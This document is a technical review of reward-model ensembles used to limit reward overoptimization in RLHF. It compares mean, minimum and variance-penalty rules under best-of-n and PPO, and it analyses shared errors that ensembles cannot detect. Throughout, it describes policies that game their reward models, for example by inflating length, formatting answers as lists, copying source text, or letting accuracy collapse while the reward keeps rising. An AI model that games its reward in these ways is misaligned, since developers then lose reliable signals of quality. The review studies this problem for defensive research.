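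The penalty makes a clearer difference under PPO. With the smallest proxies, the mean barely beats a single reward model, and the variance rule is 8.2 points better. With the largest proxies, its lead is 6.9 points. The PPO standard deviations are around 3 points, but they describe variation across the five opponents. Every rule faced the same five, so these standard deviations do not directly give the uncertainty of the difference between two rules.

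The minimum and the variance rule perform so similarly that using one of them seems to matter more than which one is used. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, a 2024 follow-up on the same dataset with a different model family, takes the minimum, citing earlier evidence that uncertainty penalties do no better. Coste and colleagues' win rates suggest a small advantage for the variance rule in some settings, though it requires one more coefficient.

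### PPO and the KL penalty

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced the decline in gold reward but did not eliminate it. Both finished with higher gold reward than the mean and the single reward models. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to these two rules eliminated the decline with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid the decline, which substantially lowered its final gold reward.

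At a coefficient of 0.01, the KL penalty subtracts one point of reward for every 100 nats of drift, and at 0.2 it subtracts one point for every 5 nats. The weaker penalty leaves room for most of the useful changes to the policy, while the stronger one blocks many of them along with the harmful ones.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty has the same effect as stopping early, which may explain why combining it with an ensemble works. The ensemble may raise the peak and delay the decline until the policy has moved much further, so a weak KL penalty is enough to halt training before the decline begins. Coste and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

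In the main PPO comparison, each method used the KL coefficient that gave it the best final gold reward. This was 0.01 in every case except the mean with noisy labels, which did best at 0.1. The procedure treats the methods equally, but a developer without a gold model can't tune the coefficient that way.

Their comparison across KL coefficients is more useful in practice. At every value tested, the minimum and the variance rule matched or beat the average single reward model, and the advantage was largest when the KL penalty was weak. An ensemble penalty therefore reduces the harm from setting the KL coefficient too low.

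Coste and colleagues also extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Because the ensembles' gold reward remained stable, the researchers concluded that the method removes the need for early stopping. That conclusion goes too far, because the extra 7,000 steps may have added little optimization. Under a KL penalty, a policy tends to settle where drifting further would increase the penalty more than the reward. Running longer with a weaker KL penalty would be a harder test.

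The divergences in the PPO plots also need some care. Coste and colleagues estimated them as the average of

½ (log[π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)])².

This estimate is never negative and varies less from sample to sample than the plain average of the logarithm, but it is accurate only when the two policies are close. It can be far off when applied to whole responses. For example, if every response the policy gives has become e^10 times more likely, the true divergence is 10 nats, but the estimate is 50. The curves can still show which method declines first.

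### Why PPO is the harder test

Best-of-n sampling chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy. A response with probability p has at most an n·p chance of appearing among n draws, so best-of-n can multiply its probability by no more than n. With n = 12,500, a bizarre answer with a starting probability of one in a trillion has less than a one in 80 million chance of being returned, however highly the reward models score it. PPO has no such limit, and can make that kind of answer the policy's usual response if it comes up during training.

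PPO also acts repeatedly on the reward models' mistakes. In best-of-n, a penalty only reorders a fixed pool of responses, whereas in PPO the penalized score determines the next update, which changes the responses that the ensemble scores afterwards. Over thousands of steps, the policy can move toward any feature that all five models overrate. This makes PPO a better test of whether a penalty still works under strong optimization, but its results are noisier and depend on more settings. Coste and colleagues used three PPO seeds for their main comparison but only one for most of the others.

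In one of Coste and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single reward model named the right airport, then said over and over that it was a major hub and a popular destination. The best-of-n answer from a single reward model was muddled but only one sentence long. Coste and colleagues attribute the repetition to a reward model that had learned to score longer answers higher regardless of content.

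The penalized PPO policies wrote more varied answers, but not more accurate ones. The answer from the variance rule placed the airport about 70 miles east of Seattle and listed a ferry among the ways to get there. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown, so the repetitive answer, which said 10 miles from the city center, was closer to the truth. The variance rule's answer to another prompt, which asked for an analogy for cloud computing, was itself quite repetitive. We can't tell from a few samples how common such errors are, but a policy can clearly avoid a decline in the gold model's score and still give a bad answer.

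### Disagreement during training

Coste and colleagues tracked the variance of the five scores during PPO, and the results help explain why the penalty works. With clean labels, the variance started low and almost tripled when the policy optimized the mean, but rose only slightly under the variance rule. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew to about 2.5 times its initial value under the mean, but rose only about 20 percent under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. A KL penalty of 0.01 reduced the final variance a little further.

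This pattern fits the idea that an unpenalized policy moves toward responses that some of the models overrate. The variance rule rewards low variance, so low variance under it shows mainly that PPO optimized its objective. The evidence that this improved the responses comes from the gold reward.

An ensemble can have low variance and still make large errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. They attributed this partly to the models being similar, since all were fine-tuned from the same language model. Coste and colleagues' five reward models also share a base. Their penalty evidently captured some useful disagreement, but the variance is a poor guide to how much error remains.

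### Label noise

Label noise makes the ensemble look better. It increases disagreement between the models, makes overoptimization visible within the range the experiments could reach, and raises the best-of-n gain in gold score from 30 to 75 percent. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with 35 percent of labels flipped and found that the ensembles still helped.

All five reward models were trained on the same flipped labels. The seed still affected how each model generalized from those labels, so averaging can cancel the part of the error that varies with the seed, but not a mistake that every model learns from the labels.

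Random flips are a favorable case in this respect because they do not consistently reward any feature of a response. Human errors often do. For example, earlier reward models learned a preference for length from human comparisons. People also tend to disagree more when two responses are close in quality, whereas a uniform 25 percent flip reverses obvious choices as often as close ones. A concurrent study by Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favorable conclusion.

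### Ensemble size, λ and scale

Four reward models did noticeably better than three, and five did about as well as four in most cases. Coste and colleagues recommend four or five. If the models' errors were independent, averaging would leave 33 percent of a single model's error variance with three models, 25 percent with four and 20 percent with five. That is a gradual decline with no sharp break at four, so the apparent threshold may partly reflect which models were in the ensemble. The default ensemble had five members, so the result is little evidence of whether ten would help.

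For the variance rule, λ = 0.5 gave the best result in best-of-n sampling, but most reasonable values worked well. Coste and colleagues suggested that users may not need to tune it. However, they tested only one family of reward models, trained on one kind of data, and λ depends on the scale of the scores, so this may not hold for other reward models. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which used five-model ensembles as a baseline, still tuned λ, choosing from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01.

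The benefit persisted across all three proxy sizes and when the researchers varied the amount of training data for the 44-million-parameter models. They describe the gain as orthogonal to the gain from larger reward models or more data, so a developer can combine them. The results with the largest proxies are especially relevant because the policy and each reward model were about the same size, which is closer to ordinary practice than using a 44-million-parameter reward model.

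PPO moved the policy more slowly with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, so Coste and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000. The gap between the ensembles and the single models was clearer after the longer run, so stopping at 3,000 steps would have understated the benefit.

### Later replications

The broadest replication covers only the averaging result. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained 12,000 very small reward models. These took as input embeddings, the numerical summaries that a language model computes from a prompt and response, instead of text. They averaged the predictions of ten models and tested the averages on two tasks, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5 to 45 percent, with errors more likely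 when two responses were close in quality.

Averaging improved performance significantly, and the gain shrank as the labels became cleaner. This result, obtained with a more realistic error model, supports Coste and colleagues' finding about noise. Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to conservative modeling, which is doubtful because a plain average does not penalize disagreement. They did not test a variance penalty or PPO, and their datasets of 500 responses per prompt limit best-of-n to about 5 nats.

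Results for the penalties themselves are less encouraging. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) proposed a small add-on network that corrects a reward model's scores, and compared it with ensembles. In its 3,000-step PPO test, modeled on Coste and colleagues', policies trained with the minimum or the variance rule began to overoptimize early, and the plain mean did better. On a benchmark of fixed responses, the single reward model scored 42.7 on average and the three ensembles scored between 41.1 and 41.9. The benchmark does not measure overoptimization, and the base model was close to chance on its pairwise comparisons, so the ensembles had little reliable signal to combine.

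Coste and colleagues had left open whether ensembles would help when developers retrain the reward model on fresh feedback during optimization. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied that case in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues, a policy with 410 million parameters, and proxy reward models built from models with 70 and 160 million. In each of four rounds, they used new preferences on 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 PPO steps. Their ensembles combined the reward models from successive rounds by taking the mean or the minimum of their scores.

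Overoptimization decreased over the rounds, but a small amount remained after the fourth whichever options the researchers chose. Pooling the preference data from all rounds made the most difference, which suggests that adding new data may help more than combining old reward models. The remaining overoptimization does not contradict Coste and colleagues' result, because Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a hundredth of the one that removed the decline in the earlier work.

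As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the full experiment (all three rules, single-model controls and a range of KL coefficients) on substantially larger models. Some papers that propose other methods do use ensembles of larger models as baselines. For example, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) includes all three rules, using reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on four public preference datasets.

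*UMM-RM* (2025) tested ensembles of four reward models based on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. The single reward model it proposes instead, built by merging several expert subnetworks, generally earned higher gold scores during PPO than the ensembles did under the mean, minimum or variance rule. The weakest version of that model fell behind the mean at some training steps, which suggests that the mean may have been at least competitive with the two penalties. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, so these baseline results are weaker evidence than a replication designed to test the penalty. Still, they give reason to doubt that the advantage Coste and colleagues found for penalties over a plain average will appear in every PPO setup.

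## Choosing ensemble members: one pretrained base or several

All five reward models in Coste and colleagues' experiments started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues call such a group a finetune ensemble, because its members differ only in their fine-tuning seed. The members of a pretrain ensemble start from bases pretrained separately with different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues published a comparison of the two in December 2023, in which pretrain ensembles did better in most tests. Averaging the members' scores produced nearly all the benefit in best-of-n sampling, and a penalty for disagreement more often hurt than helped. Neither kind of ensemble stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all its members made.

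### An early negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found a weak link between disagreement and error in an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained base. They fine-tuned copies of one 417-million-parameter language model on human comparisons of summaries. Each copy had its own randomly initialized scoring layer and trained on its own random half of the data. Using the copies' disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for labeling worked no better than choosing at random.

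The researchers ran a second test to see whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault. A model trained on all the human data generated the labels, so the true probability of each label was known exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. (A correlation of 1 would mean that sorting the pairs by disagreement also sorted them by error.) Larger ensembles and larger models raised the correlation only modestly.

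Gleave and Irving conjectured that fine-tuning needs little data because the model stays close to its pretrained starting point, but that this also keeps the fine-tuned copies close to one another. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead of a single large one, but did not test the idea.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with T5, a family of Google language models. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, which Google calls base, large and XL), using a different random seed each time. The seed determined the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

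The first of the three tasks, TL;DR, uses human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The second, helpfulness, uses comparisons of replies in a conversation with an assistant, about 22,000 of which were used for the reward models. In the third, XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles and the reward measures whether the article supports the summary. The reward models for this task learned from individually labeled examples, so their scores have no arbitrary constants to remove.

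The best-of-n tests went up to n = 64 on TL;DR and n = 32 on Helpfulness. This is fairly light optimization, with a KL divergence of at most 3.2 and 2.5 nats respectively, compared with 8.4 in Coste and colleagues' experiments. For RLHF, the researchers ran PPO separately at each of several KL coefficients for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. They preferred this to measuring rewards throughout a single run because a policy partway through training may not have the best reward achievable at its current divergence.

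Gold reward came mainly from T5-XXL, a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preference data. On TL;DR, it predicted held-out human choices with 79.5 percent accuracy, compared with an average of 71.4 percent for the 3-billion-parameter models. On Helpfulness, the gap was smaller, at 71.5 percent to 69.2 percent, which makes T5-XXL a less convincing stand-in for true quality there.

At each size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on both preference tasks. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, validation results did not predict how differently the models would behave under optimization.

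### How much error a shared base hides

The researchers had one reward model choose the best of n responses and the other 24 score its choice. Four of those 24 share the chooser's pretrained base, and 20 do not. At n = 1, where there is no selection, the chooser, the same-base models and the different-base models give the same average score. As n grows, the chooser's average rises above the other two because it selects responses that it overrates.

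For the 3-billion-parameter TL;DR models at n = 64, the chooser gave its selected response an average score of 2.88. Models with the same base gave that response 2.63, and models with other bases gave it 2.35. The chooser's score is therefore 0.25 above the same-base score and 0.53 above the other-base score, so checking with same-base models would detect about 47 percent of the overstatement that other-base models detect. The table repeats this calculation for every model size, at n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness.

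| Task and size | Chooser's score | Same base | Other bases | Share of overstatement found with same base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 27% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 29% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 47% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 36% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 48% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 59% |

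The share rises with model size on both tasks. A shared base may therefore matter less for larger reward models, though three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend. But the total overstatement is larger at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million on TL;DR, and it barely changes on Helpfulness.

If the scores and errors are normally distributed, the last column also estimates the share of seed-dependent error variance that comes from fine-tuning, with the rest coming from the base. If that share is 47 percent, averaging five models on one base reduces only the fine-tuning part and leaves about 62 percent of the seed-dependent variance, while averaging five models on different bases leaves 20 percent. The calculation excludes errors that all 25 models share, so even the other-base scores of 2.35 may be too high.

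Seed-dependent error also accounts for only part of the apparent gain at this level of optimization. Going from n = 1 to n = 64 raised the chooser's own score by 2.21 and the other-base scores by 1.68. About three quarters of the apparent gain therefore also showed up in the scores of models with different bases, which limits how much any ensemble can add.

Models that share a pretrained base also pick the same response more often. At n = 64, two 3-billion-parameter TL;DR models picked the same response for 43 percent of prompts if they shared a base and 26 percent if they did not. For the 220-million-parameter models, the figures were 59 and 30 percent. Random picks would match 1.6 percent of the time. Two models can pick different responses without either choice being bad, because a pool of 64 may hold several of nearly equal quality.

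Reward models also disagreed more during RLHF, as in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs. Every 2,000 steps on TL;DR, the researchers sampled five summaries per post and measured how closely pairs of reward models' rankings correlated. The correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretrained bases.

### Averaging helps in best-of-n, and the penalty adds little

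The next table shows how often T5-XXL scored the selected response above one from the starting policy. The penalized score is the mean minus one standard deviation. These win rates are not comparable with those from Coste and colleagues, because their baseline was responses already optimized against single reward models.

| Task and size | Single model | Finetune, mean | Finetune, penalized | Pretrain, mean | Pretrain, penalized |
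|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.5% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

Averaging five reward models built on one pretrained base raises the win rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points over a single model. Spreading the five across different bases (a pretrain ensemble) adds another 1.1 to 3.6 points. Adding an uncertainty penalty to the mean changes its win rate by −1.9 to +1.0 points and lowers it in nine of the twelve comparisons. The penalty does best with the smallest pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem. Using the minimum or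 the median instead does not help either. With the largest pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, they reach win rates of 88.3 and 88.9 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for the mean.

This test puts a penalty at a disadvantage. With n at most 64, there is little overoptimization to prevent, and the noise in a standard deviation of five scores can reorder good responses at random. Eisenstein and colleagues also fixed the penalty's coefficient at 1, and a smaller one might have done less harm. Their results still weigh against using a penalty at ordinary values of n, because a penalty with any coefficient has to outperform a plain average, which needs no tuning.

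For the same scoring compute, a single larger reward model often works better than an ensemble. On TL;DR, a pretrain ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models (1.1 billion in all) won 72.1 percent of comparisons, against 79.2 percent for a single 770-million-parameter model. Five of the 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion in all) about matched one 3-billion-parameter model, at 85.0 and 85.3 percent. On Helpfulness, the smaller ensemble did slightly worse than the single 770-million-parameter model, while the larger ensemble beat the 3-billion-parameter model by 1.3 points. An ensemble makes more sense for someone who already uses the largest reward model available or expects to optimize much harder than best-of-64.

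### Under RLHF, the choice of base matters more

PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, and T5-XXL reward sometimes fell even as the RLHF objective improved. These drops happened most with single reward models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and least with pretrain ensembles. The clearest example is Helpfulness with 220-million-parameter reward models. The entries below are T5-XXL rewards, and the KL penalty gets weaker from top to bottom.

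| KL coefficient | Single model | Finetune, mean | Finetune, penalized | Pretrain, mean | Pretrain, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

At a KL coefficient of 0.3, the choice of method hardly matters because the policy can't move far enough to exploit errors in any of the reward models. At 0.025, the single reward model produces a worse policy than it did under the strongest KL penalty, and a finetune ensemble recovers only a little of the loss. The policy trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble keeps most of its reward.

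At a KL coefficient of 0.025, the pretrain mean scores 1.57 higher than the single model, but a developer who tuned the coefficient against a good judge would gain only about 0.3. They would choose 0.1 for the single model and get 1.43, or 0.05 for the pretrain mean and get 1.75. The larger benefit of the pretrain mean is protection from choosing too weak a KL penalty.

The penalty has no consistent effect here. With a coefficient of 0.025, it raises the finetune ensemble's reward from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowers the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and a coefficient of 0.01, it slightly improves the pretrain ensemble on both tasks and worsens the finetune ensemble on both. The published tables have no error bars, so some of these differences may be noise.

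Pretrain ensembles did not always prevent the decline. On TL;DR with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced T5-XXL reward under every method, including the pretrain mean, where it fell from −0.34 to −0.82. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore drew more negative conclusions than Coste and colleagues, who had reported that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization.

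The advantage of separate bases shrank with larger reward models on TL;DR. At 770 million parameters and a coefficient of 0.01, T5-XXL reward was 1.43 for the single model, 1.56 for the finetune mean and 2.04 for the pretrain mean. At 3 billion, the figures were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so using five bases instead of one made almost no difference. This comparison is imperfect because two runs with the same coefficient can end at different KL divergences. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reward against divergence, pretrain ensembles were consistently ahead. Still, the similar rewards at 3 billion fit the earlier finding that models on the same base had more independent errors at this size.

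On XSum/NLI, both kinds of ensemble helped only slightly. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that a reward for factual consistency leads every model to the same easy strategy, keeping summaries short.

### A judge that had not seen the preference data

T5-XXL was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models it was used to evaluate. If they had all learned to overrate some feature from that data, T5-XXL would also score a policy too highly for exploiting it. The researchers therefore added a second judge, a large PaLM 2 model that was not trained on the comparisons and was prompted to choose the better of two responses. They ran it eight times on each pair in each order and took the majority vote. Because this took a lot of computation, they used it only for policies optimized against the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

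In best-of-n, ensembles also beat single reward models on both tasks by PaLM 2's ratings. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but the ensemble types did not differ significantly on Helpfulness. In RLHF, pretrain ensembles reached an equal or better win rate at a lower divergence.

Evaluation with PaLM 2 also showed more reward hacking than evaluation with T5-XXL. Under RLHF, win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, in runs where T5-XXL scores showed less of a problem or none. This casts doubt on the absolute rewards in the T5-XXL tables, especially at the weakest KL penalties, where the ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models seemed to keep improving. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, since it was broadly the same under both evaluators. However, PaLM 2 is also a language model with its own biases,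 and the study included no human evaluation of the optimized policies.

### Lists, long summaries and missing numbers

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what policies wrote after being optimized against the plain mean of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models. They identified five ways in which the outputs had moved far from both the starting policy and the preference data.

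- On Helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent. In the preference data it was about 8 percent, among both preferred and rejected responses.
- On TL;DR, summaries became twice as long, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- TL;DR summaries also copied more from the post. The longest sequence of characters shared with the source doubled in length.
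- On XSum/NLI, summaries became much shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers, which makes a summary less specific and gives it fewer chances to be wrong.

These changes occurred whether PPO optimized against the ensemble or against each member alone, although only three of the five members produced the surge in lists. The researchers did not plot the same statistics for a penalized ensemble, but when most or all of the members reward a feature, there is little disagreement to penalize.

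It's also not certain that all of these changes made the outputs worse. Some readers may like lists, and the labelers mildly preferred longer summaries. The case for calling the changes reward hacks rests on how extreme they are. A slight preference in the comparisons led to a doubling of length, and lists increased sixfold with no visible preference for them. A developer who compared the frequency of lists in preferred and rejected responses would therefore have found no sign of a problem.

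Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, where small differences between models change their predictions. The failure occurs because RLHF can push the policy far from that boundary and from all the training examples, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction and give scores that are too high. The researchers expect other methods that ignore distance from the training data to fail in the same way, and recommend research on methods that account for it.

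### Starting from different model families

The researchers released all 15 of their pretrained models, but few developers will pretrain five modern language models just to build an ensemble. Starting from different companies' models is easier. These models differ in training text, architecture and vocabulary as well as in seed, so their errors might overlap less.

Some differences between model families survive reward-model training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings. They scored every word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward model gave higher rankings to words about freedom and success, and the Gemma one to words about love and friendship.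 With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. The two models came close together only with about 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both.

By contrast, an experiment in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that different base models had different biases before reward-model training but similar biases after training on the same preference data. Both results could hold if preference data overwrite the base model's tendencies only on matters that the comparisons cover. In that case, mixing model families would help with errors inherited from pretraining but do little about errors learned from the labels.

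Mixing model families may also reduce bias toward the policy's own style. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test on 977 prompts in which reward models slightly favored responses written by their own base model or its relatives. If all five reward models came from the policy's own family, they would all share this bias.

But more disagreement isn't always more useful, because reward models can disagree without either being clearly wrong. For example, a Llama reward model might score an answer about freedom higher, while a Gemma one scores an answer about love higher. An uncertainty penalty would lower both answers' scores and favor a bland answer that no model scores highly. Averaging handles such differences better because it only dilutes each model's preference.

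Errors also overlap across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that its nine prompted language-model judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated 3.5 for a panel of ten. In the latter study, the overlap was stronger among the accurate frontier models, including models from different providers. A prompted judge is not a fine-tuned reward model, so these figures don't transfer directly, but they are a reason not to treat five model families as five independent ensemble members.

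*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested an ensemble of five judges from three families on school mathematics problems, where it chose among 32 answers from a very small language model. The ensemble beat single judges modestly, and neither the minimum nor an uncertainty penalty clearly beat the mean. On the 120 test problems, the mean selected 12 correct answers and the penalized score selected 13. The experiment doesn't show whether mixing families helps, because both of its earlier two-judge panels came from a single family, leaving no cross-family pair for comparison. There still seems to be no controlled comparison of one family with several that uses the same preference data and strong PPO optimization.

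The closest evidence from reinforcement learning is discouraging. Rentschler and Roberts (2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics by asking language models whether each answer was correct. The reward was the log-probability of "Yes", averaged over four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. Averaging logarithms is already somewhat conservative, because one evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability near zero lowers the reward sharply.

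The mixed panel made the reward smoother than a single evaluator did, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly even when the answer was wrong. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which changed as it trained, and none had been fine-tuned on preferences, so a panel of dedicated reward models might delay the collapse. In a separate run without the panel, Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer for 1 percent of the training problems, and accuracy declined only slightly.

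## Checking for errors that every member shares

An uncertainty penalty cannot correct an error that every member of an ensemble makes, because the error causes no disagreement. Mixing model families doesn't rule out such errors. To find them, a developer needs information from outside the ensemble, such as a separate judge or tasks with known answers.

### Common and individual error

Suppose J reward models score a response whose true quality is q. The score from model j is

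r_j = q + c + u_j,

where c is an error common to all the models and u_j is that model's individual error. Averaging the scores leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by J. Disagreement depends only on the individual part, because q and c are the same in every score and cancel when one subtracts the mean.

If each model's total error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the common part has variance ρσ² and the individual part (1 − ρ)σ². This gives two formulas, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* set out in August 2026:

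Var(mean error) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the variance of the J scores, which the variance rule subtracts. The formulas assume that the scores have a common zero for each prompt. The error in the mean and the disagreement always add up to σ², so higher correlation increases the error by as much as it reduces the disagreement. The table shows this for five models with σ² = 1.

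| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Equivalent number of independent models | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the mean's error variance by a third but halves the disagreement between members. With λ = 0.5, the average penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so it weakens as the mean becomes less reliable. Adding more models helps little, because an ensemble of any size reduces error variance no more than 1/ρ independent models would, which is two models at ρ = 0.5.

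The formulas also imply that if the errors are normally distributed and equally large for every response, disagreement carries no information about the error in the mean, so penalizing it only adds noise to the ranking. A penalty helps if responses with larger errors also cause more disagreement. That probably happened in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, where disagreement grew as an unpenalized policy drifted.

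But members can disagree less even when their errors are larger. Suppose errors on familiar responses have σ² = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, while errors on unfamiliar ones have σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9. The mean's error variance is about six times as large on the unfamiliar responses (0.92 compared with 0.15), yet the members' expected disagreement is slightly lower (0.08 compared with 0.10). The variance rule would then penalize the riskier responses less.

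In the extreme case, all five models overrate a response equally. Suppose a bad response has a true quality of 1, but every model scores it 3. A good response has a true quality of 2 and gets scores of 2.3, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.9. The mean, the median, the minimum and both penalized rules all give the bad response 3, and none gives the good response more than 2. A stronger penalty increases the bad response's lead. With λ = 10, the bad response still gets 3, while the good one drops from 2.0 to 1.68.

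### Why the scores alone cannot identify a shared error

If every model in an ensemble scores long answers one point higher than short ones, the long answers may be one point better, or they may be no better and every model may overrate them. The scores are the same in both cases, and so are their mean and the disagreement and correlation between models.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives a short general proof. Take any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from the common error:

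r_j = (q + h) + (c − h) + u_j.

No score changes, but the common error is now different. The proof works for any number of models and any way of combining them.

Further assumptions can get around this limit. CARE, a method for combining judges' scores, models each score as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences that several judges share. It can separate the two without correct answers, but the separation is reliable only to the extent that its assumptions hold.

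### How selection exploits the error that remains

Best-of-n sampling turns errors in the mean score into a systematic overstatement. The same work derives an upper limit on this overstatement for K candidates (n in best-of-n), assuming that the mean's error has variance v and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

1. The selected response's overstatement cannot exceed the largest error z among the K candidates.
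2. For any positive number t, e^(t · largest z) is at most the sum of e^(tz) over all K candidates. Each term in that sum averages at most e^(t²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2.
4. This is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K).

The limit on overstatement grows slowly, in proportion to √(log K). For five models with ρ = 0.5, it is 2.04 at K = 32 and 3.36 at K = 12,500, so increasing the number of candidates about 390-fold raises the limit by 65 percent. The expected loss in true quality, compared with choosing the best candidate, is at most twice this limit.

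Both limits are loose. In simulations with 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, the average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of its limit, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12 percent of its limit. The limits apply to PPO only if the errors still satisfy the same assumptions after each update, and PPO can violate those assumptions by moving the policy toward responses that the models overrate.

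The paper's test on school mathematics problems used the GSM8K dataset. The researchers evaluated all 31 combinations of the five reward models, so the comparison between ensembles and single models doesn't depend on which single model was chosen.

With 32 candidates, the five-model ensemble selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 5.8 points). Its score also overstated the selected answer's correctness by 0.107 less, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. That reduction is nearly four times the gain in correct selections, so the ensemble improved the score's accuracy much more than the choice of answer.

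No other rule, including CARE, clearly beat the plain mean, but the test was weak. Only about 3 percent of the small language model's answers were correct, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32 answers, so a better rule had few chances to outperform the mean.

The researchers also tried to use the theory to calculate a certificate, which is a guaranteed upper limit on a real ensemble's error. They estimated the error variance from 80 pairs of answers and added a safety margin for sampling error. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the margin was about 0.61, so all 855 certificates gave the largest error the scoring scale allowed and were uninformative. The researchers calculated that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

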